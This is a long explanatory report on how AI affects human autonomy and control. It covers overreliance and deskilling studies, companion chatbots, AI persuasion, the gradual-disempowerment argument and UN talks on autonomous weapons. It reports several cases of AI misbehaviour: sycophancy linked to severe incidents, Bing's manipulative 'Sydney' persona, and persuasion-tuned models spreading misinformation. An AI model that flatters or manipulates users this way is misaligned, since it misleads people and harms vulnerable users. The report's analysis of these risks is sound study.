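A smaller study suggests that expertise only partly protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82 and 45 per cent.

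Following a machine is often sensible. If software is right 95 per cent of the time and a doctor 85 per cent, a doctor who always follows it makes fewer mistakes than one who ignores it. A hospital would also not knowingly buy software that is wrong as often as the suggestions in this experiment. The results are more useful as a warning about human oversight, because a minister who promises that a person will always make the final decision is relying on that person to notice when the machine is wrong.

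Researchers have proposed several remedies for overreliance on AI. People seem to rely less on a machine's first suggestion if they have to think slowly and deliberately. Their early experience with a system also shapes how they use it later, so showing them its mistakes at the start may help. Employers can run "reliance drills" to check whether staff depend on AI too much. These measures all take time, which many organisations buy AI to save.

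### Loss of skill through delegation

People have long handed mental work to tools, such as a shopping list or a calculator. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. It frees attention for other things, but people who stop practising a skill may lose it, and people who delegate it early may never learn it.

The best-known study of whether using AI weakens people's skills concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The doctors still did some examinations without the software. The researchers compared those done in the first three months after it arrived with examinations from the three months before.

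Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The fall can be written in two ways:

$$28.4\% - 22.4\% = 6.0 \text{ percentage points}, \qquad \frac{6.0}{28.4} \approx 21\%.$$

The doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per thousand, a relative fall of about a fifth. Bengio and colleagues write that the doctors' ability to detect tumours "had dropped by 6%", which is the absolute fall in percentage points and makes the loss sound smaller than it was.

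A fall of a fifth in three months would be alarming if AI alone caused it, but the study cannot establish that. It compared two periods, and the patients in the second may have differed in unrecorded ways. The doctors were also busier in the second period, with nearly 1,400 colonoscopies, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Tired doctors might find fewer growths with or without AI. The size of the fall is also quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

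It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill or just paid less attention on days without the software. A doctor can correct inattention fairly quickly, but relearning a skill might take months. Either problem would matter if a hospital's software failed, though a hospital where it almost never fails might accept the loss if patients do better overall.

Evidence about ordinary thinking is weaker. In Gerlich's (2025) study of 666 people, those who used AI tools more scored much lower on a scale of critical thinking. The participants assessed themselves, and the study doesn't establish whether AI makes people think less critically or people who dislike that kind of effort use AI more. Bengio and colleagues call this research nascent and want further studies.

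People also choose freely to give up some skills. Few people who can no longer do long division in their heads feel that calculators have taken away their independence. On Mackenzie's account, losing a skill matters more if a person needs it to work out what she values or to judge the help she gets. Critical thinking is such a skill, and so is an endoscopist's ability to spot abnormalities, because someone has to notice when the software is wrong.

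### Emotional dependence on companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are designed for emotional conversation, often in the role of a friend or partner. In a survey of 404 regular users, most said they kept using the chatbots for fun or out of curiosity, and some said they wanted company.

People can become attached to a program even when they know it is a program. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot whose users read understanding and empathy into its simple replies. The review compares this to seeing faces in clouds. Fluent and emotional language gives an impression of a mind, and knowing that a computer produced the language may not dispel that impression.

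Attachment becomes emotional dependence when it involves craving, submission and self-deception. OpenAI reports that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, or about a million people, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. The company has not shown that ChatGPT caused the attachment, and outsiders cannot easily check the figure because they lack access to the conversations.

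AI companions can relieve loneliness for a while. In one experiment, researchers asked 600 people online to spend 15 minutes with an AI companion or a real person, watch YouTube videos or do nothing. Loneliness fell by an average of 20 percentage points among those who used the companion and 19 among those who talked to a person, and did not fall in the other two groups, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools could fight the loneliness endemic*. However, 15 minutes online with a stranger is a low standard for human company. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but was temporary, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*.

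Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a longer trial with 981 people over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. At first the voice chatbots seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Regardless of the chatbot's format or the type of conversation, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

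This last result gets the most attention, but it is only a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots, but participants largely chose how long to use them, so lonely people may have used them more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so we can't tell how participants would have felt after four weeks of not using one.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either using a companion chatbot or playing word games, and found no significant difference in their social health. This is reassuring about moderate use, but people who depend on a companion use it for longer than that, and researchers could hardly assign people to become dependent.

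Together, the trials suggest that an AI companion can relieve loneliness for an hour or a week, does little to most people's social lives over a few weeks, and may be bad for a minority who use it heavily. Nobody knows how large that minority is. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) similarly reports growing evidence that chatbots won't cure loneliness. *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds* (BMJ Group, 2025) reports that doctors and researchers want regulation and studies of how common the risks are.

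Companies can make dependence more or less likely through design. One study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that training language models to sound warm or empathetic made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including confirming false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. People who turn to an AI companion because it is kind may therefore get worse information for making decisions about their lives.

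### Persuasion

Someone who changes her mind after hearing a good argument has lost no autonomy. She may lose some if the argument is false, if she doesn't realise that anyone is trying to influence her, or if the persuader exploits a weakness that has nothing to do with the question. The persuasion studies mostly measure how far people's opinions move, rather than whether people lose autonomy.

AI can persuade people at low cost because a model can answer each person's objections at any hour and produce any number of plausible claims. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, who each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. According to the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), extra training increased the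 models' persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27 per cent.

These increases are relative, so if a model moves people by 8 points on a 100-point scale, one that is 51 per cent more persuasive moves them by about 12. This kind of training can make small, publicly downloadable models as persuasive as the best ones, so restricting access to frontier models would not solve the problem.

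The findings on accuracy are more worrying for autonomy. The panel reports that raters judged 15 to 40 per cent of the claims made by models optimised for persuasion to be probably misinformation, and that false claims were as persuasive as true ones. Someone who changes her mind because of an invented statistic may be reasoning carefully, but from a false premise.

In laboratory research cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one model optimised for persuasion shifted opposition voters' attitudes by up to 25 percentage points. That is a large effect, but it is the upper end of the range, and people can easily tell a researcher they have changed their minds without going on to vote differently.

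AI may be less persuasive outside the laboratory, because people in experiments have agreed to hear the argument out, while people at home can leave the conversation. Political opponents can also use the same technology. The effects of two equally persuasive models might cancel out, though voters would not necessarily be better informed.

AI may also influence people who aren't arguing with anyone. In one experiment, participants wrote about a topic with a chatbot's help, and both their texts and their own opinions moved towards the opinions in its suggestions. They presumably thought they were only getting help with the wording. The effect is smaller than a campaign might want, but it probably threatens authenticity more than open persuasion does, because people cannot resist an influence they don't notice.

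### The UN Scientific Panel on autonomy and children

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put autonomy in the title of a chapter, along with cultural and individual flourishing and child safety. The chapter does not define or measure autonomy. Its findings concern the conditions for autonomy, such as mental health, privacy and access to AI in one's own language.

The panel's members found that companion chatbots offer benefits, including short-term relief from loneliness, but bring risks of dependency, manipulation and harm in a crisis. They estimate that at least 24 per cent of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, though evidence on safety has not kept up with this use. They also cite studies that found harmful responses in 9 per cent of interactions.

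The panel is particularly concerned about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. Sycophancy can encourage paranoid or suicidal thinking, and the panel links it to several severe incidents, including deaths. Bengio and colleagues were more cautious in February, writing that there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. They thought vulnerable people may both use AI more and suffer more from it.

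The difference is smaller than it looks, because a court may find that a chatbot contributed to one death even if nobody can detect an effect on mental health across the population. Bengio chairs one of the two bodies and co-chairs the other, so they are not fully independent and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

The panel's clearest finding about children is that AI-generated sexual abuse material is increasing exponentially and that people use deepfake tools to make sexualised images of real children. These are grave violations, but they do not depend on a child relying on AI. Talking toys are more relevant to autonomy. The panel warns that small children may form one-sided attachments to them and miss some of the human contact they need for early development. It also accepts that AI, with suitable safeguards, could improve children's access to information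 and education.

A child who becomes dependent on a chatbot may never develop the independence that an adult in the same position would lose, and neither the child nor her parents would necessarily notice. This is a good reason for particular caution with children, but the main experiments on loneliness and persuasion used adults, and nobody has followed children with talking toys into adulthood. For now, a government that restricts such toys is relying mainly on what psychologists already know about child development.

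### Where AI widens people's choices

Some uses of AI clearly add to people's autonomy. AI can make medical and scientific texts easier to understand, and can help people with opposing views have more constructive conversations. Specialist chatbots, which are available at night when few therapists are, have produced small to moderate improvements in depression, and people who are less depressed can usually do more of what they want.

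These gains depend on the language people speak. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise current models for only a small fraction of them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that machine translation has mistranslated smallpox as syphilis, and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides", in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. An English speaker with the same illness might get a clear explanation in seconds. Tigrinya speakers may have less control over their treatment because they cannot rely on AI, whereas most warnings about autonomy concern people who rely on it too much.

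The benefits of AI also make its risks harder to reduce. People delegate work to AI because it is convenient, and Bengio and colleagues point out that making them work without it would remove some of the gains and go against their wishes. A school can ban AI for a term so that pupils learn to write, but a government that banned it for adults to protect their autonomy would override much of that autonomy.

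### How experts rate the loss of agency

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues allows a rough comparison with other dangers. Late in 2025, 272 experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks might do over the next five years. They expected the five most severe to be dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" was not among them.

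The experts gave each of the 24 risks a more than 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even if governments and companies adopt pragmatic safeguards. Only five risks stayed above 10 per cent in that scenario, and loss of agency was not one of them, so the experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at between 5 and 10 per cent.

That figure is startling next to a study of 19 endoscopists, but "catastrophic" was a broad category that included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. One hundred billion dollars is roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output, so a fairly ordinary financial crisis would qualify. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm.

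The ratings are averages of personal judgements, and the study cautions against treating them as real-world frequencies. They are most useful for ranking the risks. The experts were also forecasting, whereas the studies of skill, loneliness and persuasion record what has already happened to particular people. None of those studies found anything close to a catastrophe, but most did not last long enough to detect one.

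The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to the risks overall, but gave developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies the most responsibility for dealing with them. This seems right for personal autonomy, because a user can put the phone away but only the company can decide how strongly its chatbot is designed to keep her talking.

### From individual users to humanity

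A politician who says that AI is making humanity less independent needs evidence that its effects on individuals last, outweigh what people gain, and reach most people. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimates that over a billion people, roughly one in eight, use conversational AI every week. Across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI at all.

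Adding up the effects on individuals may also give the wrong answer, because people who rely on the same system tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose nine officials vote on whether a housing scheme is lawful, and each of them, working alone, is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority gets it wrong is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.2^{k}\, 0.8^{9-k} \approx 2\%.$$

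If all the officials on the committee follow the same AI model, and it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, each official makes half as many mistakes as before. But the committee is then also wrong 10 per cent of the time, five times as often as before. A researcher who tested the officials one by one would conclude that AI had helped, and would miss the rise in the committee's errors.

The numbers are invented, and real officials often make the same mistakes anyway because they read the same guidance, but the problem is realistic. Bengio and colleagues note that applications in healthcare, finance and education rely on a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, and that even separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways. Experiments on individual users are not designed to detect this kind of harm.

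The evidence therefore supports fairly specific warnings to hospitals, schools and the makers of companion chatbots. It gives some reason to worry that people will become worse at supervising AI, which would make a collective loss of influence more likely. It does not establish that humanity is already losing its autonomy. To find out, researchers would have to follow large groups of people and the institutions they work in for years, and they would need data on chatbot use, most of which chatbot companies hold.

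## The argument that humanity could lose influence gradually

Humanity could lose influence over its future even if AI left everyone's skills and judgement intact. A factory worker who is as good at her job as ever still loses bargaining power when a machine does it for less. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people, and that AI could end this dependence without any machine rebelling.

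### The argument in steps

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Large institutions, such as markets and governments, serve people tolerably well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these institutions deliberately, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy. Institutions also have to serve people because they need their work, taxes, consent and attention.
3. AI could supply much of what institutions now need from people.
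4. Competition rewards companies and governments that replace people with AI, and those that refuse fall behind.
5. As institutions come to need people less, people lose both kinds of influence.
6. The economy, culture and the state affect each other, so people who lose influence over one find it harder to defend their influence over the others.
7. Humanity could therefore lose its influence permanently, even if every AI system does what its owner asked.

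The argument depends mostly on the second step. Kulveit and colleagues say that people tend to overlook how much institutions depend on them, because nobody has seen a society whose institutions could run without them. The lack of an example also makes the claim hard to test.

Chin and colleagues compare the argument with Bales (2024), who distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people: it could exercise power over them, undermine their ability to get what they want, or take over the key role in determining the future. People could lose that role and still live very comfortably.

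Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but don't put a number on it. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 per cent chance, on top of other dangers, that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely in the 2030s. His estimate is one person's judgement, and predicting extinction is a much stronger claim than predicting a loss of influence.

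### The economy

In the United States, payments for labour have amounted to about 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending to about 70 per cent. Most people get the money they spend by working, so companies largely make what working people want. For example, a customer can buy coffee because somebody pays her for her work, and farmers, shippers and baristas want her money.

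Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and left people to do the rest. A calculator is useless without someone who knows what to calculate. If AI can also decide what to calculate, people may have no better job to move to.

Employers would have several reasons to replace accountants with AI. Accountants need years of training, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Governments also tax and regulate human work much more heavily than AI. And if students expect AI to take over accountancy, fewer will train as accountants, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

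Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. If the model is right, a few years of rising pay would be poor evidence that workers are safe.

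### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art as things that spread when people adopt them. A recipe may spread because the food is good and a conspiracy theory because it is exciting, but both need people to pass them on. A belief that ruins the communities holding it therefore tends to disappear with them. This limit on harmful beliefs would weaken if AI systems produced, recommended and even consumed much of culture.

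In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and later models learned from those posts and articles. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but the character spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

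Human culture could also flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools for making and sharing art than ever but remain marginal in the states where they live.

It is hard to say exactly what people would lose in this case. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture also shapes what people want, so people might come to like a culture that serves them badly.

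### The state

Governments have always needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Following the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped push governments to educate their citizens and give them political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Automated surveillance and weapons would let him suppress protests without relying on those officers.

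People also apply the laws, so a clerk or judge can decide that a rule makes no sense in a particular case. If AI systems draft and interpret the laws, citizens may need another AI system to find out what they are allowed to do.

The closest existing parallel is a rentier state, which relies more on income such as oil revenue than on taxes from its citizens. Its government can often buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups, and has less reason to listen to everyone else.

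### How a failure in one area weakens the others

People usually expect the economy, culture and the state to correct each other, as when governments regulate companies or voters punish governments. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the same connections can do harm. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes.

Suppose AI puts half of a country's office workers out of a job. The government can support them with grants, but people whose taxes used to fund the state now depend on it. If AI-generated media persuade them that this dependence is fine, the government can regulate the media, which gives officials more power over what citizens hear. Citizens can demand more referendums to keep the officials in check, but the same media will influence how they vote. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because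 each solution relies on another institution that is under similar pressure.

### A state that no longer lives on taxes from work

In an invented example, a state raises 100 billion crowns a year, mostly from taxes on work. Thirty years later, it raises twice as much, mainly from five AI companies.

| Source of revenue (billion crowns, invented) | Today | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on work | 70 | 10 |
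| Taxes on the five AI companies | 5 | 160 |
| Other taxes | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

Suppose a tenth of all taxed work stops for a year because of a strike. If taxes on work make up a share $s$ of revenue, the government loses $s \times 0.1$ of its revenue:

$$0.70 \times 0.1 = 7\% \text{ today}, \qquad 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5\% \text{ in 30 years}.$$

If the five companies pay equal amounts, each provides 32 billion crowns, or 16 per cent of revenue. Losing one of them would therefore cost the government 32 times as much as the strike, so a finance minister would probably give a company's threat to leave the country priority over the strike.

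Strikes and tax revolts by citizens have lost most of their force. The government also has less financial reason to keep citizens educated and healthy, because it loses little tax revenue when they cannot work. They still pay some other taxes, such as those on food, but when they buy the food with state grants, the government is only getting its own money back.

Citizens keep their property and their rights to vote, protest and go to court. They may even be better off, since the government can afford to be generous. But if it cuts their grants or postpones an election, they have fewer ways to make it regret doing so.

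A government in this position will not necessarily turn against its citizens. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy, but it was already democratic when companies found the oil, and its government still needs Norwegians' work and taxes.

### Kasirzadeh's account of a gradual collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another gradual route to catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions from AI weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh calls this the accumulative hypothesis. Most warnings instead involve what she calls a decisive risk, such as a superintelligent system that suddenly takes over.

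Her scenario is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch almost everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A country might cope with any one of these problems, but it may not survive a long blackout if millions of people are already out of work and nobody believes the emergency broadcasts.

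Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how a disturbance in one part of a system spreads to others and may grow as it does. A small trading error, for example, can set off a chain of automated responses across financial markets. A modest shock can push an already fragile system over a threshold from which it does not return.

The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, by contrast, doesn't require a collapse. People could lose their influence in a country with low crime, excellent services and a growing economy. A government worried about Kasirzadeh's scenario would look for blackouts, fraud and falling trust, and would invest in backup systems. These measures wouldn't help much against gradual disempowerment, whose early signs might look like improvements.

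The accumulative hypothesis also holds that an existential catastrophe could result from many of the harms that critics say doomsday warnings overshadow, such as disinformation and job losses. Its main weakness is that Kasirzadeh does not explain how to assess thresholds, leaving that to other work, so governments cannot tell from her account whether their country is close to one.

### Little influence now and influence lost for good

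Most people in history have had little say in how they were governed, but many of their descendants gained one. South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships that needed to invest in education and the rule of law. Kulveit and colleagues consider this a substantial reason why both became democracies about two generations later.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses different quantities for people's influence at a given time, $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$, and their chance of avoiding a permanent loss of it, $Q_{\text{agency}}$. If $F$ is a dangerous process, such as steady delegation to AI, then

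$$P(\text{permanent loss of influence} \mid F) = 1 - Q_{\text{agency}}.$$

People under an unstable dictatorship may have little influence now but a good chance of gaining it later. The citizens of the imaginary state might instead still influence policy but have little chance of recovering that influence once they lost it.

A claim that humanity's loss of influence would be permanent needs its own evidence. Kulveit and colleagues mainly argue that even the worst governments of the past needed people, so their subjects kept some influence and regimes that neglected basic needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove that dependence. This is a good reason to worry, but citizens might still regain influence by winning an election or benefiting from a conflict among the powerful.

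### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both gradual accounts leave out how societies respond. He finds that they describe plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, such as strikes or political movements. In his reading, they present people as onlookers while society moves towards catastrophe.

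He has several counterexamples from history. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

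Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different laws and institutions. A country with strong social security might absorb job losses that would cause riots elsewhere. He thinks the most serious disruption may come before the most advanced AI, because people act on what they expect to happen, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

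This is fair criticism of the gradual accounts as forecasts. It is a weaker objection to the claim that people could lose their influence, since they could resist and be defeated. Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kasirzadeh also allows for temporary recoveries, though her model generally trends towards greater fragility.

Kulveit and colleagues, who wrote before Jedlička, expect that a government with advanced AI could predict protests and shut them down. They and Jedlička may be right about different periods. Workers can resist effectively while employers and governments still need them, so much depends on whether they organise early enough. Relative disempowerment would make early organising harder, because people who are getting richer have less reason to protest.

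A simpler objection is that people would stay in charge because they would own the machines. Kulveit and colleagues accept that shares, redistribution or a universal basic income could keep people prosperous, but they do not accept that this would keep them in charge. They cite Millidge (2025), who points out that the English landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

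The comparison supports only part of their case, because the entrepreneurs were also human. But it suggests that owning today's most valuable assets may not protect anyone for long when the economy changes quickly. Many people also own no shares, so they would have to rely on the generosity of those who do, or on the state.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that elections might continue but matter less. If ministers rely on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, voters can replace the ministers without changing much.

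Pensioners are a problem for this reply and for the argument as a whole. Governments don't need their work, yet politicians in many democracies court them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and many own property. Nobody knows whether the right to vote would protect a whole population whose work the government did not need.

### Remedies and ways to measure influence

Another answer is that parliaments could pass laws to stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring people to oversee critical decisions, restricting the assets AI systems may own, and taxing revenue from AI to support people and subsidise their participation in important sectors. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind one that does not.

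Another drawback of the proposed tax is that, if it succeeds, the government will depend on AI companies for revenue, as in the imaginary state. This doesn't make the tax a bad idea, but control of the money matters as much as the amount.

Other proposals would strengthen people's influence directly. They include faster and more representative democratic procedures, requirements that AI output be understandable to people, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. A tenant might send such a delegate to a planning hearing he has no time to attend, but he would still have to know what he wanted and notice if the delegate argued for something else.

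Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to track how much influence people have. Their proposed measures could give an early warning, though each has practical difficulties.

| Area | Proposed measure | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital | Many people and AI systems work on the same task |
| Economy | Share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes | Managers may sign decisions that they did not really make |
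| Economy | Amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision | Companies may not want to disclose it |
| Culture | Share of popular content that people, rather than AI, mainly created | Authors may hide their use of AI |
| Culture | How common and how close relationships between people and AI are | Chatbot companies hold most of the data |
| State | Complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it | Tax law was hard to understand long before AI |
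| State | AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces | Governments keep much of this secret |
| State | How far elections and other democratic procedures still influence policy | Many other things influence policy too |

No single measure would be enough to show that people are losing influence. A rise in AI's share of GDP might just mean that people have better tools. It would be more worrying if people's share of income also fell and elections had less effect on policy. Kulveit and colleagues also propose watching how AI helps turn one kind of power into another, for example through lobbying. They don't say at what point the loss of influence would become critical.

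AI companies mostly don't test for this danger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers six risks, including gradual loss of control. Leading companies typically base their tests on three of the other risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Gradual loss of control would be hard to test for, because a test of one model cannot show what happens when thousands of organisations use it to replace people.

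Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They think that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough, because a society full of such systems might still stop serving people who contribute little to it.

### How far the idea has reached governments

The idea has reached some officials, mainly through scientists. The safety research agenda that scientists agreed on in Singapore in 2026 lists gradual disempowerment as one way humanity could lose control, and cites Kulveit and colleagues. It recommends studying the process and discussing how people can keep meaningful control over institutions. The agenda gives the subject two sentences in a long technical document that does not cover policy or commit any government to anything.

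Some speakers have come close to the argument without using the term. Jack Clark presented much of its economic side to the Security Council in 2023, when he warned about companies that sell a substitute for human work. Pope Francis's worry about a judge who lets a program make the final decision fits the argument's claims about the state. If enough judges did the same, human justice could disappear without anyone abolishing it.

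More often, leaders speak of humanity's future as something people might hand over to machines. Guterres's remark about leaving humanity's fate to an algorithm suggests a decision that somebody could refuse to make. In gradual disempowerment there may be no such decision, because people lose influence through thousands of sensible purchases by companies, ministries and families. Governments can try to agree that no machine may launch a nuclear missile, but it is much harder to forbid a town council to buy software that handles housing applications a little better than its staff do.

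## Human control over weapons and nuclear launch, 2014 to 2026

Leaders discuss human control most concretely when the subject is killing. Unlike gradual disempowerment, an attack happens at a particular moment, so people can ask who decided on it, and nobody can reverse that decision for those killed. The laws of war already require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to answer for unlawful attacks, which gives diplomats rules to start from.

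Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but have not agreed on a treaty. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write a document that may not be legally binding.

### One targeting decision

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack targets without a person authorising each attack. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* gives roughly this definition. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates an officer entered is not autonomous in this sense, however advanced its navigation, because the officer chose the target.

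Suppose a lieutenant sends a drone to search ten kilometres of road for military supply trucks. Its software finds a truck and classifies it as military. What she can do next depends on how the army has set up the drone.

If she has to approve the attack, the drone circles and sends her video. She notices crates of apples and a child's bicycle on the back of the lorry, and refuses. If she only has a veto, the drone attacks after 15 seconds unless she stops it, and she may be watching five other drones at the time. If she can only watch, because the army gave her a screen without a stop button or because jamming blocks her commands, the software alone determines whether the drone attacks the driver.

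Even in that last case, a person chose to launch the drone and decided where to send it and what it should look for. An army can therefore claim that people control every weapon it uses. Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" to rule out this defence. The British group Article 36 popularised it from 2013, but governments have never agreed on a definition. Most proposed definitions require that the person understands how the weapon behaves, knows enough about the target and its surroundings, has the time and means to stop the attack, and answers for the result.

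The lieutenant with 15 seconds and six drones probably doesn't have meaningful control, even though her stop button works. But people can sometimes have meaningful control without approving every shot, as when a ship's captain switches on a gun that fires only at incoming missiles, over open sea, for the length of one alert.

American officials prefer the more flexible phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". For example, a commander may decide that very little human judgment is appropriate when missiles are incoming.

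### Eleven years of talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Experts first met in May 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017.

In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. They agreed that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons, and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. They also agreed not to anthropomorphise the technology. The principles refer to "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms, rather than "meaningful human control", and they prohibit nothing that was previously legal.

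In 2019 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called machines that can kill without human involvement "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant". In 2023 he asked countries to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The treaty would ban weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons.

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough but resolutions only recommend.

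| General Assembly vote | Main request | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | A report on countries' views | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| December 2024 | Consultations in New York | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| December 2025 | Finish the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |

Russia and Belarus voted against all three resolutions, and India voted against the first. The United States changed sides under President Donald Trump and voted against the resolution in 2025, along with Russia, Belarus, Burundi, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China abstained that year.

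On the same day, the United States also opposed a resolution on military AI that did little more than arrange informal discussions in Geneva. Its delegation objected to "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Kratsios had told the Security Council much the same that September.

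### The case against a ban

The most practical argument against a ban is speed. Suppose a ship's radar detects eight missiles 9 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. The crew has

$$t = \frac{9{,}000 \text{ m}}{300 \text{ m/s}} = 30 \text{ seconds}.$$

If eight missiles are heading for a ship and an officer who needs ten seconds to check each one has time to approve at most three shots, the other five missiles hit the ship. For decades, navies have used guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and few people want to remove them.

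This is a good argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but the main proposals don't call for that. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. It would only restrict the others, so the ship could keep its gun. Speed is also dangerous, because two automated defences could respond to each other's mistakes before either government knows that shooting has started.

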